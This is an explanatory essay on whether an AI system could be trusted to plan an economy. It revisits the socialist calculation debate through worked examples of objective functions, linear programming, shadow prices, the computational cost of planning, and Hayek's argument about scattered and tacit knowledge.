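# Can a planning AI be trusted to design an economy that maximises welfare?

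## What a planning AI would be asked to do

A planning AI is an AI system with authority to set quantities, prices, taxes or subsidies across an economy to pursue a stated goal. No country has put one in charge of its economy. The idea is part of a much older argument about central planning, in which one authority plans production and investment instead of leaving them to the separate decisions of buyers and sellers. From the 1920s to the 1940s, economists argued over whether such a plan could work (the "socialist calculation debate"), and most considered the question settled after the Soviet collapse.

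In late August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the Financial Times, tried to reopen the socialist calculation debate. *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), published by INDEP, a network of people who favour democratic economic planning, includes an extract from his article. In it he grants that a planned economy was "never remotely realistic — until now", and suggests that AI might make one realistic if the technology fulfils even a portion of its promise. He thinks an AI with access to the data from every transaction could predict who wants or needs what, and who can make it at what cost, better than prices do. Such a machine, he wrote, "would surely bury Hayek", meaning Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central authority could collect the knowledge that market prices carry.

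The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) had weighed AI central planning against decentralisation three years before Sandbu's column, and a month before it the Russian business daily Vedomosti ran *Управление будущим* (2026) ("Managing the Future"), on AI as a tool of state planning. But Sandbu's column drew quick replies from economists. Valentin Boboc of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, answered that the calculations are too large for any computer, and that markets create the numbers a planner would feed into it. The blogger Streetwise Professor, in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, added that an AI that learns from transactions would lose its source of data on the day it replaced them. In APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from a Dutch pension investor, the writer allowed that AI might solve today's problem of supply and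 demand but denied that it could discover tomorrow's products. Saifedean Ammous, whose post appears in the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), considered the debate over knowledge irrelevant because he sees the absence of private property as the obstacle.

This debate took place in columns and blog posts, and several of the participants had picked their side long before AI came along. The disagreement among the critics is more interesting. Boboc thinks the plan cannot be calculated, the APG columnist thinks perhaps it can, and Ammous thinks it makes no difference whether it can. They are answering different questions, and distinguishing those questions takes a small example.

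### Trousers and shoes

Suppose a town makes its own trousers and shoes, and has 1,200 hours of labour a week to spend on them. A pair of trousers takes two hours and a pair of shoes takes three. Someone has to decide how many of each to produce.

Every planning problem has the same four parts as this one: choices, constraints, an objective function and information. The choices here are how many pairs of trousers and how many pairs of shoes to make. Constraints are limits that any plan must respect. Here, two hours for each pair of trousers plus three for each pair of shoes may not exceed 1,200 hours. The objective function is the formula that scores every possible outcome, and an optimising system tries to make that score as large as possible. The information here is the number of hours each product takes, which is needed to write down the constraint.

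If a computer plans production and its objective function is the total number of items, the best plan is 600 pairs of trousers and no shoes, because trousers take less time to make. The arithmetic is correct, but the town is left without shoes. Changing only the objective function, to the number of people with a complete outfit, makes the best plan 240 pairs of each, which uses exactly 1,200 hours.

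The information can also be wrong. Suppose the leather is stiff this season, so a pair of shoes actually takes four hours to make, and the cobblers know this. The plan for 240 outfits then needs 1,440 hours, but the town only has enough hours to make 200. A faster computer would not have prevented this error, because someone had to ask the cobblers, and they needed a reason to answer truthfully.

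A real economy is larger than the town, and its list of goods is never finished. The APG columnist gives the example of the iPhone, which no consumers were clamouring for in 2006. A planner who chose the best mix of existing telephones that year would have left it out.

### Why efficiency does not settle it

A planning AI could be asked to make the economy efficient. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Almost anyone would object to the waste in an outcome that fails this test, because some change would help at least one person and hurt no one.

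Unregulated markets can fail to maximise welfare. Suppose a town's dye works is upstream of a fishery, and dyeing one pair of trousers kills fish worth 3 coins. The trousers cost 20 coins to make and sell for 20. A customer who values them at 21 buys them and gains 1, while the fishermen lose 3. If the fishermen could have paid the customer 2 coins not to buy the trousers, both sides would have been better off by 1. The dead fish are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Pollution is the usual example, but externalities can also be benefits, as when a neighbour's bees pollinate an orchard. Correcting externalities is the most modest and most plausible role for a planning AI, because the market price is known to be wrong in these cases.

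Efficiency, however, gives no basis for choosing between a richer, unequal town and a poorer, equal one. Take two households in the town, one of them highly skilled. If the skilled household keeps most of what it earns, it works long hours, and the households end the week with goods worth 100 and 20. If the town shares everything equally, the skilled household works less, and each ends with 50. Suppose too that in neither case could the town do more for one household without taking from the other. Both outcomes are then Pareto efficient, because moving from the unequal outcome to the equal one leaves the skilled household 50 worse off, and moving back leaves the other household 30 worse off. The efficiency test does rule out a plan that leaves each household with 45, since both could have 50.

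To choose, the planner needs a social welfare function, which is an objective function that turns the situations of everyone in a society into one score or ranking. One such function adds up everybody's goods, and ranks the unequal town higher, by 120 to 100. Another counts only the goods of whoever has least, and ranks the equal town higher, by 50 to 20. Both are computable, and there are many others in between.

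Streetwise Professor, a critic of planning, makes the same observation about the theory behind markets: there are many Pareto efficient allocations, "with very different distributive consequences". This gave hope to the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planner could pick an efficient allocation that was also more socially desirable than the one the market happened to reach. In his account of their proposal, Streetwise Professor asks "by whom?", which the proposal leaves open. The same question applies to the market's distribution, which nobody selected on its merits either.

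### Quantities, prices, taxes and advice

How much the town would be handing over depends on the job it gives the machine.

The most ambitious job is to set production quantities. The AI orders 240 pairs of trousers and 240 pairs of shoes, assigns the workers and materials, and either decides who receives the goods or lets people buy them. To do this, it needs to know everything in the example and much more, such as sizes, workers' skills, the condition of the sewing machines and the stiffness of the leather.

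An AI could instead set prices and leave production to the workshops. In Lange and Lerner's version of this scheme, the planner posts a price for shoes, raises it if there are queues, lowers it if shoes pile up unsold, and keeps adjusting until supply meets demand. The AI would not have to know in advance how long a pair takes to make, because it could learn this from how the cobblers respond to the price. The scheme depends on people who really buy and sell, and on cobblers who respond as independent businesses would.

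The least demanding of these jobs is to adjust taxes and subsidies in an ordinary market. In the dye example, the AI would add a tax of 3 coins to each pair of trousers. The customer who values them at 21 would then not buy them, while one who values them at 30 still would. The law professor Ted Parson has imagined such a system, called "Max". *Artificial Intelligence Can't Replace Free Markets. Really!* (2025) summarises it as adding taxes and subsidies until it has neutralised every externality. Max doesn't need most of what the cobblers know, but it must put a monetary value on the dead fish and on every other harm and benefit that prices miss, including those for which no market exists.

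Real systems can mix these jobs. Streetwise Professor describes how regional grid operators in the United States dispatch electricity. Power companies submit offers and buyers submit bids for each location and each hour, or even every five minutes, and the operator's optimisation program uses them to compute which plants should run. This is central planning of an industry by computer, and it happens daily. But it doesn't prove that the rest of the economy could be planned the same way, because the program relies on figures that companies supply in an auction where their own money is at stake, and electricity is much more uniform than a product like shoes.

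Giving advice differs from all of these because someone has to accept the advice before it can do harm. Governments already take advice from economists and their models, and AI systems have begun to produce the underlying research. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a programme in which AI agents use public data to estimate the effects of policies, such as Switzerland's ban on second homes. *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that he and a colleague had an AI verifier check 1,000 of the resulting papers. All of them contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. A separate check of 100 papers written by human economists and accepted by leading journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable, and the AI systems'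 record may well improve. The error rate matters less here than the lack of review, because a planning AI's mistakes would go straight into policy, for example as a wrong tax rate.

A planning AI that is formally only an adviser can end up setting policy in practice. This happens when a minister signs whatever it recommends because nobody in the ministry can check the recommendations.

### Computation, knowledge and goals

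The case of the trousers and shoes shows three ways a plan can fail, and each raises a question about any planning AI. Can it compute the plan? Can it learn what it needs to know? Who decides what counts as welfare?

Boboc's reply to Sandbu is mainly about computation. Without money, an economy with 10 goods has 45 possible pairs of goods to trade against each other, and an economy with a million goods has nearly 500 billion. He also cites an estimate by Lucas Engelhardt that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion consumers means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take the leading supercomputers 10.5 quintillion years. These figures depend heavily on what the planner has to do. The 480 trillion comes from multiplying the number of goods by the number of consumers, so it applies only to a planner that decides each person's consumption individually. An AI that set prices would have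 to maintain a list of 80,000 prices, and one that taxed dye would have an even shorter list.

The knowledge question remains even with unlimited computing power. DBx (2026), a blogger at Café Hayek, points to a statement by the AI company Thinking Machines that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by the people who acquired it in their work, not for lack of intelligence. A cobbler's feel for this season's leather is one example. It is open to dispute whether this argument proves planning impossible or only shows that it has been hard so far. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Hayek nor his teacher Ludwig von Mises conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle, and he thinks this is why AI has been able to revive the debate.

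Sandbu's case rests on prediction, which answers the knowledge question but not the question of goals. An AI might predict perfectly that one resident wants a third pair of shoes and would pay well for it, and that another needs a first pair and cannot pay. Even with all the relevant facts about both residents, it could not determine which of them should have the shoes until somebody instructed it how to weigh a want against a need, and the transaction data does not contain that instruction.

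Another difficulty, on which socialists disagree, is that a society may not know its values before it starts producing. *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, in The Ideas Letter, criticises the economist Aaron Benanav's proposed investment boards for applying ready-made values to production from outside, leaving no room for values that people discover as they work. If this criticism is right, it applies at least as strongly to an objective function fixed in advance.

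### What it would mean to trust one

Trusting a planning AI would first require trusting its competence, in both computation and knowledge. It would also require trusting its goal, because a highly competent planner with the wrong objective function would efficiently produce 600 pairs of trousers and no shoes. Since a town could easily be mistaken about either, it would need a way to notice and correct the error.

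Ammous's argument about property is most relevant to this last point. He says Amazon plans successfully for hundreds of millions of workers, suppliers and customers, while socialism failed in tiny Estonia, and that the amount of data does not explain the difference. Amazon's owners lose their own capital when a plan is bad, whereas a minister loses nothing. He thinks a computer that allocates capital nobody owns is in the same position as the minister. He goes too far in treating ownership as the only thing that matters, because the owner of the dye works can ruin the fishery for years without losing any money. But he does identify a check on bad decisions that more data would not supply. A firm that keeps making the wrong shoes eventually runs out of money, and a government that keeps making the wrong decisions can lose an election. A planning AI faces no such check unless the people who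 give it authority also arrange for someone to be able to take that authority away.

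## The case for planning by computation

People who think a computer could plan an economy usually start by arguing that a market is a slow way of solving a very large set of equations. Buyers and sellers try out prices until no goods go unsold and no orders go unfilled, and those prices are the solution. If so, a machine could solve the equations directly. It could also solve them for a goal that society had chosen, whereas a market gives the most weight to the people with the most money.

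### Equations, and a way round them

In 1908, the Italian economist Enrico Barone set out the equations that an imaginary ministry of production in a socialist state would have to solve. Some require the supply of each good to match the demand for it, and others require its price to match its cost. The same equations describe a perfectly competitive market in equilibrium. This encouraged socialists, but as Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Barone doubted whether a ministry could collect the numbers and keep them current, and he thought the system was too large to solve in practice.

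Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins later made the same complaint about size. Lange answered in 1936 that the planners did not need to solve the equations at all, because they could find the right prices by trial and error:

1. The planning board announces a price for every input, such as steel, machine time or electricity. Any starting prices will do.
2. The managers of public enterprises treat these prices as fixed. They choose the cheapest mix of inputs and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price.
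3. Households choose their jobs and spend their incomes as they would in a market.
4. The board raises the price of whatever ran short and lowers the price of whatever piled up. Then the managers and households decide again.

The process stops when no shortages or surpluses remain, and Lange assumed that it would reach that point. Hayek replied that a board could never change its prices as fast as conditions change. Some socialists worried instead that if the first price of, say, steel was too low, several industries would order steel that did not exist, and their customers would go short as well, before the board could correct the price.

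### A plan for bread and coats

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming while working on a production problem for the plywood industry, according to the website of C4SS, a market-anarchist think tank. The method finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums.

Take a town that makes bread and coats. A batch of bread uses one hour of labour and three units of power. A coat uses two hours of labour and two units of power. The town has 100 hours and 180 units a day. Suppose someone has already decided that a batch of bread counts for 2 and a coat for 3, leaving aside where such weights come from. If x is the number of batches and y the number of coats, the problem is:

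- maximise 2x + 3y
- with x + 2y ≤ 100 (labour)
- and 3x + 2y ≤ 180 (power)
- and neither x nor y below zero.

On a graph, the plans within these limits fill a straight-sided shape, and one of its corners is always a best plan. Here there are four corners, and the one where the town makes nothing scores 0. If the town makes only bread, the power runs out at 60 batches, for a score of 120. If it makes only coats, the labour runs out at 50, for a score of 150. At the last corner, both resources run out together. Subtracting the labour equation from the power equation leaves 2x = 80, so x = 40 and y = 30, which gives the best score, 80 + 90 = 170. A large economy has far too many corners to check one by one, so the simplex method, which the American mathematician George Dantzig developed in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the score each time, until no neighbour is better.

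The solution also gives the value of extra resources. If the town had one more hour of labour, the best plan would be 39.5 batches and 30.75 coats, which would raise the score by 1.25 to 171.25. Economists call the gain in the objective from one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price, so the shadow price of labour is 1.25. One more unit of power would raise the score to 170.25, so the shadow price of power is 0.25.

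At these shadow prices, an hour of labour is worth five units of power, so sending someone to work at the power station is worthwhile only if each hour there produces more than five units. The planner can also judge a new product without solving the whole problem again. A hat that uses one hour of labour and two units of power takes resources worth 1.25 + 0.50 = 1.75 away from bread and coats, so the town should make hats only if a hat is worth more than 1.75. The same method works for limits unrelated to machinery. The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that a planner could add a cap on pollution. The cap's shadow price would be the output that the town gives up by not polluting slightly more.

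Shadow prices also prove that the plan is the best one. At these prices, the inputs for a batch of bread are worth 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 and the inputs for a coat are worth 2.50 + 0.50 = 3, which is the amount each product adds to a plan's score. Any plan's score therefore equals the value of the resources it uses. All the town's resources are worth 125 + 45 = 170, so no plan can score more than that.

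But the prices hold only within limits. If the town had more than 180 hours of labour, it would run out of power first, and an extra hour would be worth nothing.

Lange's procedure would arrive at these same prices. If the board priced labour at 1 and power at 0.25, bread would cost 1.75 to make and a coat 2.50. Both would be profitable, and the workshops would ask for more labour than the town has, so the board would raise its price. With labour at 1.25 and power still at 0.25, both products break even. A workshop that breaks even on every coat has no reason to make 30 instead of 20, so in this example the board would need to set quantities as well as prices.

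Kantorovich's mathematics has therefore appealed to both sides. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, imagines an economy in which machines do all the work and management, and asks whether it would be centrally planned. He observes that Kantorovich, though a planner, generally gets the credit for showing that production is most efficient when competing agents respond to prices. The bread-and-coats example supports only part of this claim. It shows that at the right prices no workshop could gain by leaving the best plan, but those prices came from solving the whole town's problem at once. Showing that competing agents would find them unaided requires a further argument.

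### What the computer was for

In 1967 Lange wrote an essay on what electronic computers meant for his old dispute with Hayek and Robbins. *Central Planning's Computation Problem* (Engelhardt, 2013) quotes his new answer to them: "so what's the trouble?" Lange said a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as a pre-electronic computing device. It was slow, it could overshoot and produce business cycles, and it enriched some people and impoverished others while prices adjusted to the right levels.

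Lange still did not want to abolish the market. He conceded that some problems might be too large for any computer, and that forecasts of what people would buy had to be checked against what they actually bought. He saw a special role for computers in long-term investment. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but building a television industry changes those conditions and creates a demand for televisions that did not exist before. Instead of relying on today's prices, planners could compute the shadow prices that would hold in the future economy, though they would need to know a good deal about that economy in advance.

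The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell developed one of the most detailed later schemes from the late 1980s onwards. They thought a computer could not solve Lange's equations in advance because it would need data on what every consumer would buy at every possible price, and on this point they agreed with Mises. They wanted to use computers to plan production and leave consumer goods to a kind of market.

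Their planners would first work out how many hours of labour go into each product, directly and through its inputs. If a coat takes two hours of tailoring and three metres of cloth, and each metre takes an hour to weave, the coat contains five hours. The loom contains labour too, as does the electricity that drives it, and the power station may itself need cloth. So the planners have to solve for all products together. For each product the equation is

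v = l + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where v is the product's total labour content, l is the labour spent on it directly, and each a is the quantity of some other product that goes into it, multiplied by that product's own labour content.

Workers receive certificates for the hours they have worked, less a deduction for things like schools, investment and care for people who cannot work. They spend the certificates in shops, where each product is labelled with the hours of labour it took to make. A marketing authority raises the price of anything that is selling out and lowers the price of anything that isn't selling. If a coat that took five hours to make sells for six, people value it at more than the labour it took, and the next plan includes more coats. If a hat that took five hours sells for only four, the next plan includes fewer hats. The shop cancels each certificate when a customer spends it,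 so nobody can accumulate certificates and buy a factory. A separate budget funds experiments with new products, which must pass the same test: people must be willing to give up at least as many hours for the product as it took to make.

This proposal is stronger than its reputation as computerised central planning suggests, because consumers' purchases supply the weights that the bread-and-coats planner had to assume. Its weakness is that it measures cost in labour. In the example, a coat takes twice as much labour as a batch of bread, but its inputs are worth only one and a half times as much when scarce power is included. A plan based on labour alone would therefore make too few coats. Mises made a similar objection about natural resources in 1920. Cockshott and Cottrell answer that labour accounting was never meant to decide everything, and that a society should settle large environmental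 questions by democratic debate. They also leave the largest investments to experts and votes. Their computer is a powerful accounting tool, but it would not make many of the decisions people would want from a planning AI.

### Newer proposals

The computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis, who works in the same tradition as Cockshott and Cottrell, has extended the computation more recently. His *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), an early version of research he published in 2021, considers planning directly in products and services, such as kilos of rice and hours of electricity, without market prices. He writes that even opponents of planning now accept that computation "should not be an issue", but he calls the objection that the planner would not know what to compute "still very valid".

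*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two simulated markets, the second with extra arbitrage and hedging. Each simulated economy had 150 sectors and 140 firms. The measure of loss combined eleven components, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. Across ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the enhanced one. When the simulation interrupted fuel supplies, the planner left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, while the ordinary market left 78 percent unmet.

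Fernández Salguero rightly warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better. His planner could use the full table of which industries supply which, but the firms could not. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 percent of sectors had no firm to serve them. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. A planner would be expected to do better than the market under those rules. The experiment is more useful as a template for a fairer comparison, in which the planner and the firms have the same technology and information.

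### Are the sums feasible?

The British economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products, counting each type of ball bearing and each design of cloth separately. He also quoted a Soviet economist who said the whole population of the world would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone. Cockshott repeats both claims in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990).

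A bigger computer may not be enough to plan an economy, because the work can grow much faster than the number of products. Products depend on one another, so the planner has to solve their equations together. With the standard textbook method for linear equations, the number of steps rises with the cube of the number of equations, so ten times as many products take a thousand times as long.

Cockshott and Cottrell's reply is that most products need few inputs. A coat needs cloth, thread and buttons, but it doesn't need ball bearings. In a table with ten million rows and ten million columns, nearly every entry is zero, and a program can skip the zeros. It can also start from a guess and improve it in rounds instead of solving the equations exactly. They calculated what this would save for an economy of ten million products, on a supercomputer from the mid-1980s:

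| Method | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | products × products × products | about 1.5 million years |
| Guess and improve, 20 rounds | products × products × 20 | about 3 years |
| The same, skipping the zeros, with 100 inputs per product | products × 100 × 20 | about 17 minutes |

The arithmetic is sound, and planners can use it to calculate the labour content of every product and how much steel, cloth and power they need for a chosen list of final goods. This makes the plan consistent, which Soviet planners could not achieve in full detail. But the arithmetic does not find the best plan, because it assumes one way of making each product and takes the list of final goods as given. Once there are several ways to make a coat and not enough power for all of them, the planner has to return to linear programming, and Cockshott himself wrote in 1990 that the computation this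 requires grows faster than the number of industries.

Shalizi calculates how much faster computing time grows than the size of the problem. The best general methods available in 2012 were guaranteed to finish within a number of steps proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε), where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m and n grow together, this number grows roughly as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

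He assumes the planner has a computer that can plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities and the calculation takes about a thousand years. Computing only the prices, as Kantorovich's allies hoped to do, would not help, because no known method finds the best prices more easily than the best plan.

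Shalizi also considers whether an economy has some special structure that would make the problem easier. If it split into separate parts, the computer could solve each part by itself, but it doesn't, because every industry draws on the same supply of labour. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to divide the problem, but a weaker one to Cockshott and Cottrell, who need each product to have few direct inputs and don't need the economy to split. Shalizi's formula gives the most time a linear programme of a given size could need, and he says that real planning problems might be easier.

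His estimate of a thousand years is also for something like a desktop computer. He reckons that computers a thousand times faster would finish within a year. The fastest supercomputers are faster than a desktop by a much larger factor, though some steps can't run in parallel because they depend on the results of others. Both software and hardware have improved since 2012. On the other hand, a thousand locations is few for a large country, and the plan would have to specify dates as well as places for perishable and seasonal goods. A consistent plan for millions of products looks feasible, and probably was by the time the Soviet Union collapsed, but nobody has demonstrated the best possible plan for every product in every town on every day.

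### Ten quintillion years

Boboc's reply to Sandbu relied on a far larger estimate. Engelhardt calculated that a computer with the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2013 would need 10.5 quintillion years to divide 80,000 goods among six billion people in the way that would produce the greatest total satisfaction. He took the figure of 80,000 from the number of consumer goods that, he says, the United States tracks for its price index.

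Several of his assumptions make the planner's task easier. Nobody has to produce anything, the computer already knows everyone's preferences, and a simple formula describes them. But he also assumed that the computer would use the exact textbook method, in which the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of equations. That choice accounts for nearly all of the 10.5 quintillion years.

In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, Cottrell (2021) objects that the method cannot even solve this problem, because it would allow a person to receive a negative number of shoes. His own program starts by giving everyone an equal share. It then moves each good from people who place a below-average value on an extra unit to people who place an above-average value on it, and repeats until total satisfaction stops rising. With 1,000 people and 1,000 goods, this took 0.6 seconds on his desktop computer.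 He estimates that Engelhardt's full problem would take five minutes on a supercomputer. He adds that no serious socialist has proposed deciding everyone's consumption this way, and that markets don't maximise total satisfaction either.

Cwik and Engelhardt accepted the criticism of the method but pointed out that Cottrell had assumed the value of one good never depends on another, although a baseball bat is worth more to someone who also has a ball. Even when they allowed every pair of goods to interact, they cut the time for the original problem to about eight minutes. They then enlarged the problem to 8.2 billion consumers (including businesses) and 373 million goods, the number on sale at Amazon. They say this version would take a modern supercomputer 108,529 years.

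That figure appears to be a thousand times too high. They count about three operations for each consumer and each pair of goods. This gives their eight minutes for the smaller problem, but about 108 years for the larger one on the machine they describe, which performs a quintillion operations per second. Their assumption that every good interacts with every other is also extreme, since owning a bat doesn't affect the value of toothpaste. If each good interacted with 100 others, one pass through the calculation would take about 15 minutes, and a few passes would normally be enough. The estimate has therefore fallen from longer than the age of the universe to a few hours at most, mostly because the assumptions changed.

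Some economists of the Austrian school, to which Mises and Hayek belonged, make the more radical claim that planning faces theoretical limits as well as practical ones. *The Incompleteness of Central Planning* distinguishes how long a computer would take to solve the problem from whether it could solve it at all. Its abstract, posted by the Mises Institute, concludes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems that planning would remain impossible even if planners overcame every practical obstacle. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) describes economic calculation as undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can tell, for every possible economy and goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. Neither result gives a planner much reason to stop, because she has only one economy to plan and can accept a good plan without proof that it is the best.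 Any linear programme with a finite list of goods is also solvable, given enough time.

### Four-sevenths of a machine hall

A more serious objection is that linear programming assumes that the hundredth coat takes the same resources as the first, and that a plan can include any fraction of anything. The second assumption does little harm when a plan calls for 39.5 batches of bread, but it is a problem for large projects.

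Suppose the bread-and-coats town can build a machine hall that would free 60 hours of labour and use 80 units of power. At the shadow prices, the labour is worth 75 and the power 20, so the hall looks well worth building. The best plan under a linear programme is to build four-sevenths of it, for a score of about 201. But the town can only build a whole hall or none. With a whole hall, it has 160 hours of labour but only 100 units of power, and its best plan is to make 50 coats and no bread. That scores 150, which is less than the 170 it scores without the hall.

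If there is one possible hall, the planner can calculate the results of building it and of not building it, and compare them. With 30 such projects there are more than a billion combinations, and each further project doubles the number. Good software can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but no known method is fast for every problem of this kind.

Increasing returns, where each unit gets cheaper as output grows, cause similar trouble. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and fuel however few passengers it carries. Lange's rule also fails here, because one more passenger costs almost nothing, and a manager who charges only that much never recovers the cost of the flight. The manager can't tell from the loss whether the flight was worth running. Markets have this problem too, since industries with large fixed costs tend towards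 monopoly. But it is a stronger objection to a planner who promises the best possible plan than to markets, which come with no such promise.

Most advocates would settle for a good plan rather than the best one. In Shalizi's formula, however, allowing an error a hundred times larger, 0.1 instead of 0.001, removes only about two-thirds of the work. Simplifying the problem saves much more. The planner can group similar products together, start from last month's plan, or divide the economy into parts and let each part optimise separately, ignoring most of its effects on the others. Shalizi remarks that each part would then look much like a firm, and the mismatches between them much like the disorder of a market, although the firms could be publicly owned.

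An approximate plan may well be enough in practice, because existing markets have unsold goods and failed projects too. The last few percent of optimisation would also be worth little if the data were wrong. In the town that made trousers and shoes, one mistake about stiff leather produced a plan that needed 20 percent more labour than the town had.

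## The case that planners cannot have the knowledge markets use

Mises and Hayek made different arguments against planning, though critics of planning often cite them together. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that planners would have no prices for machines and raw materials, so they could not tell a cheap method of production from an expensive one. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among millions of people. In a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), he added that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. Computers have weakened Mises's argument a lot, and Hayek's argument about scattered facts less. More computing power alone would hardly weaken his argument about discovery.

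### Prices for coal and machines

Mises granted that planners might know exactly which consumer goods people wanted most urgently. He also assumed that people could trade their rations with one another, so that a cigar might exchange for five cigarettes. But the community would own every mine and machine, so nobody would buy or sell them, and they would have no prices.

Mises used the example of a new railway. It would reduce the resources needed to transport some goods, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. A private builder can compare the savings with the building costs in money. He argued that planners would have only quantities such as tonnes of iron and hours of labour, with no common unit, so they could only guess whether the railway was worth building.

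Kantorovich's shadow prices supply that unit, as they did for labour and power in the town that made bread and coats, though nobody there had sold either. Mises conceded that planners might value a machine by calculating which needs would go unmet without it, which is nearly the definition of a shadow price, but he denied that they could express such values in one unit, as money does. Linear programming does this, provided the planner has an objective function and knows what each method of production uses.

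In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) defend Mises and Hayek against newer proposals for computerised planning. They say the hard part is working out which of the technically possible production plans make economic sense. In *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) answer that optimisation does this. A planner can list twenty ways of making a coat, and the program will drop the wasteful ones. They also cite Cockshott's projection that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, though so far researchers have calculated such plans only for small test economies.

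Speed matters because economies change. Mises granted that an economy in which nothing changed could do without calculation, since it could keep repeating whatever the market had last done. A plan that takes 22 minutes to compute could be redone every day, but someone would still have to tell the computer what had changed since yesterday.

Mises's readers disagree about what he proved. Salerno argues in *Why a Socialist Economy is "Impossible"* that Mises showed a socialist economy to be literally impossible, which is a stronger claim than that planners would lack other people's knowledge. The economist Don Lavoie thought Mises and Hayek were both describing a problem of knowledge. Lavoie's reading is easier to defend. The bread-and-coats town is a counterexample if Mises meant that nobody can calculate without trade in machines and materials, but not if he meant that planners would not know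 what each method uses up, because the town's planner already knew that.

### Half-empty ships

Hayek argued that no single mind has, or ever could have, all the facts needed to find the best economic plan. If one did, he conceded, finding the plan would be purely a matter of logic.

The facts Hayek meant concern particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, a foreman knows which machine is idle, and a merchant knows of surplus stock to draw on when a delivery fails. Statistics lose most of this because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. For example, a count of 400 hides in a town leaves out the fact that they are stiff this season.

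Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people who know the local circumstances. They also need some idea of what is happening elsewhere, and prices give them enough information. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know why. Demand then rises for substitutes, and later for their substitutes. Tens of thousands of people adjust, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

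Hayek thought the better system depends on whether it is easier to bring the scattered facts to one authority or to send individuals the little extra information they need to fit their plans together. In 1945 the second was clearly easier. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI is changing that. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they return to Hayek's examples of half-filled ships and surplus stock, and argue that machine learning on Walmart's sales data can now give a distant executive the advantage over a local shopkeeper.

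Tacit knowledge is harder to collect because the people who use it cannot fully put it into words or data. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave driving as an example, and said that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves, however, because their software could learn from recordings of driving without anyone having to put the skill into words.

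Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay defending Hayek, accepts this example but denies that it generalises, because driving is mostly seeing things and moving in response. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She takes in his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from the last time they met. Whoever assembles data for a lending system has to choose what to record, perhaps the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake, so the system depends on that person's judgement about what matters.

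This is a good reason to be careful with a lending system's data, but it doesn't show that the system would lend worse than the manager, who overlooks things too. A bank could have both assess the same applications and see whose borrowers repay. The result might well be different for lending, cobbling and surgery, and might change as the machines improve.

People can also hide things they could easily say. A cobbler who expects a planner to raise his quota has a reason to claim that shoes take four hours when they take three, and Soviet factory managers had similar reasons to misreport. Cockshott and Cottrell accept that planners need the right hardware and also incentives that make it in people's interest to supply accurate information (quoted by Boettke and Candela in the extract published as P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*). Extra computing power does not give anyone a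 reason to be honest, though it may help to catch some lies.

### A headquarters and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have made the strongest case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. They model who should own what when a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café. All three can put in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds, and a party gets more if it owns something the others need. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more to gain from studying her customers. The best arrangement is the one with the largest surplus, which is the value of the output minus the cost of everyone's effort.

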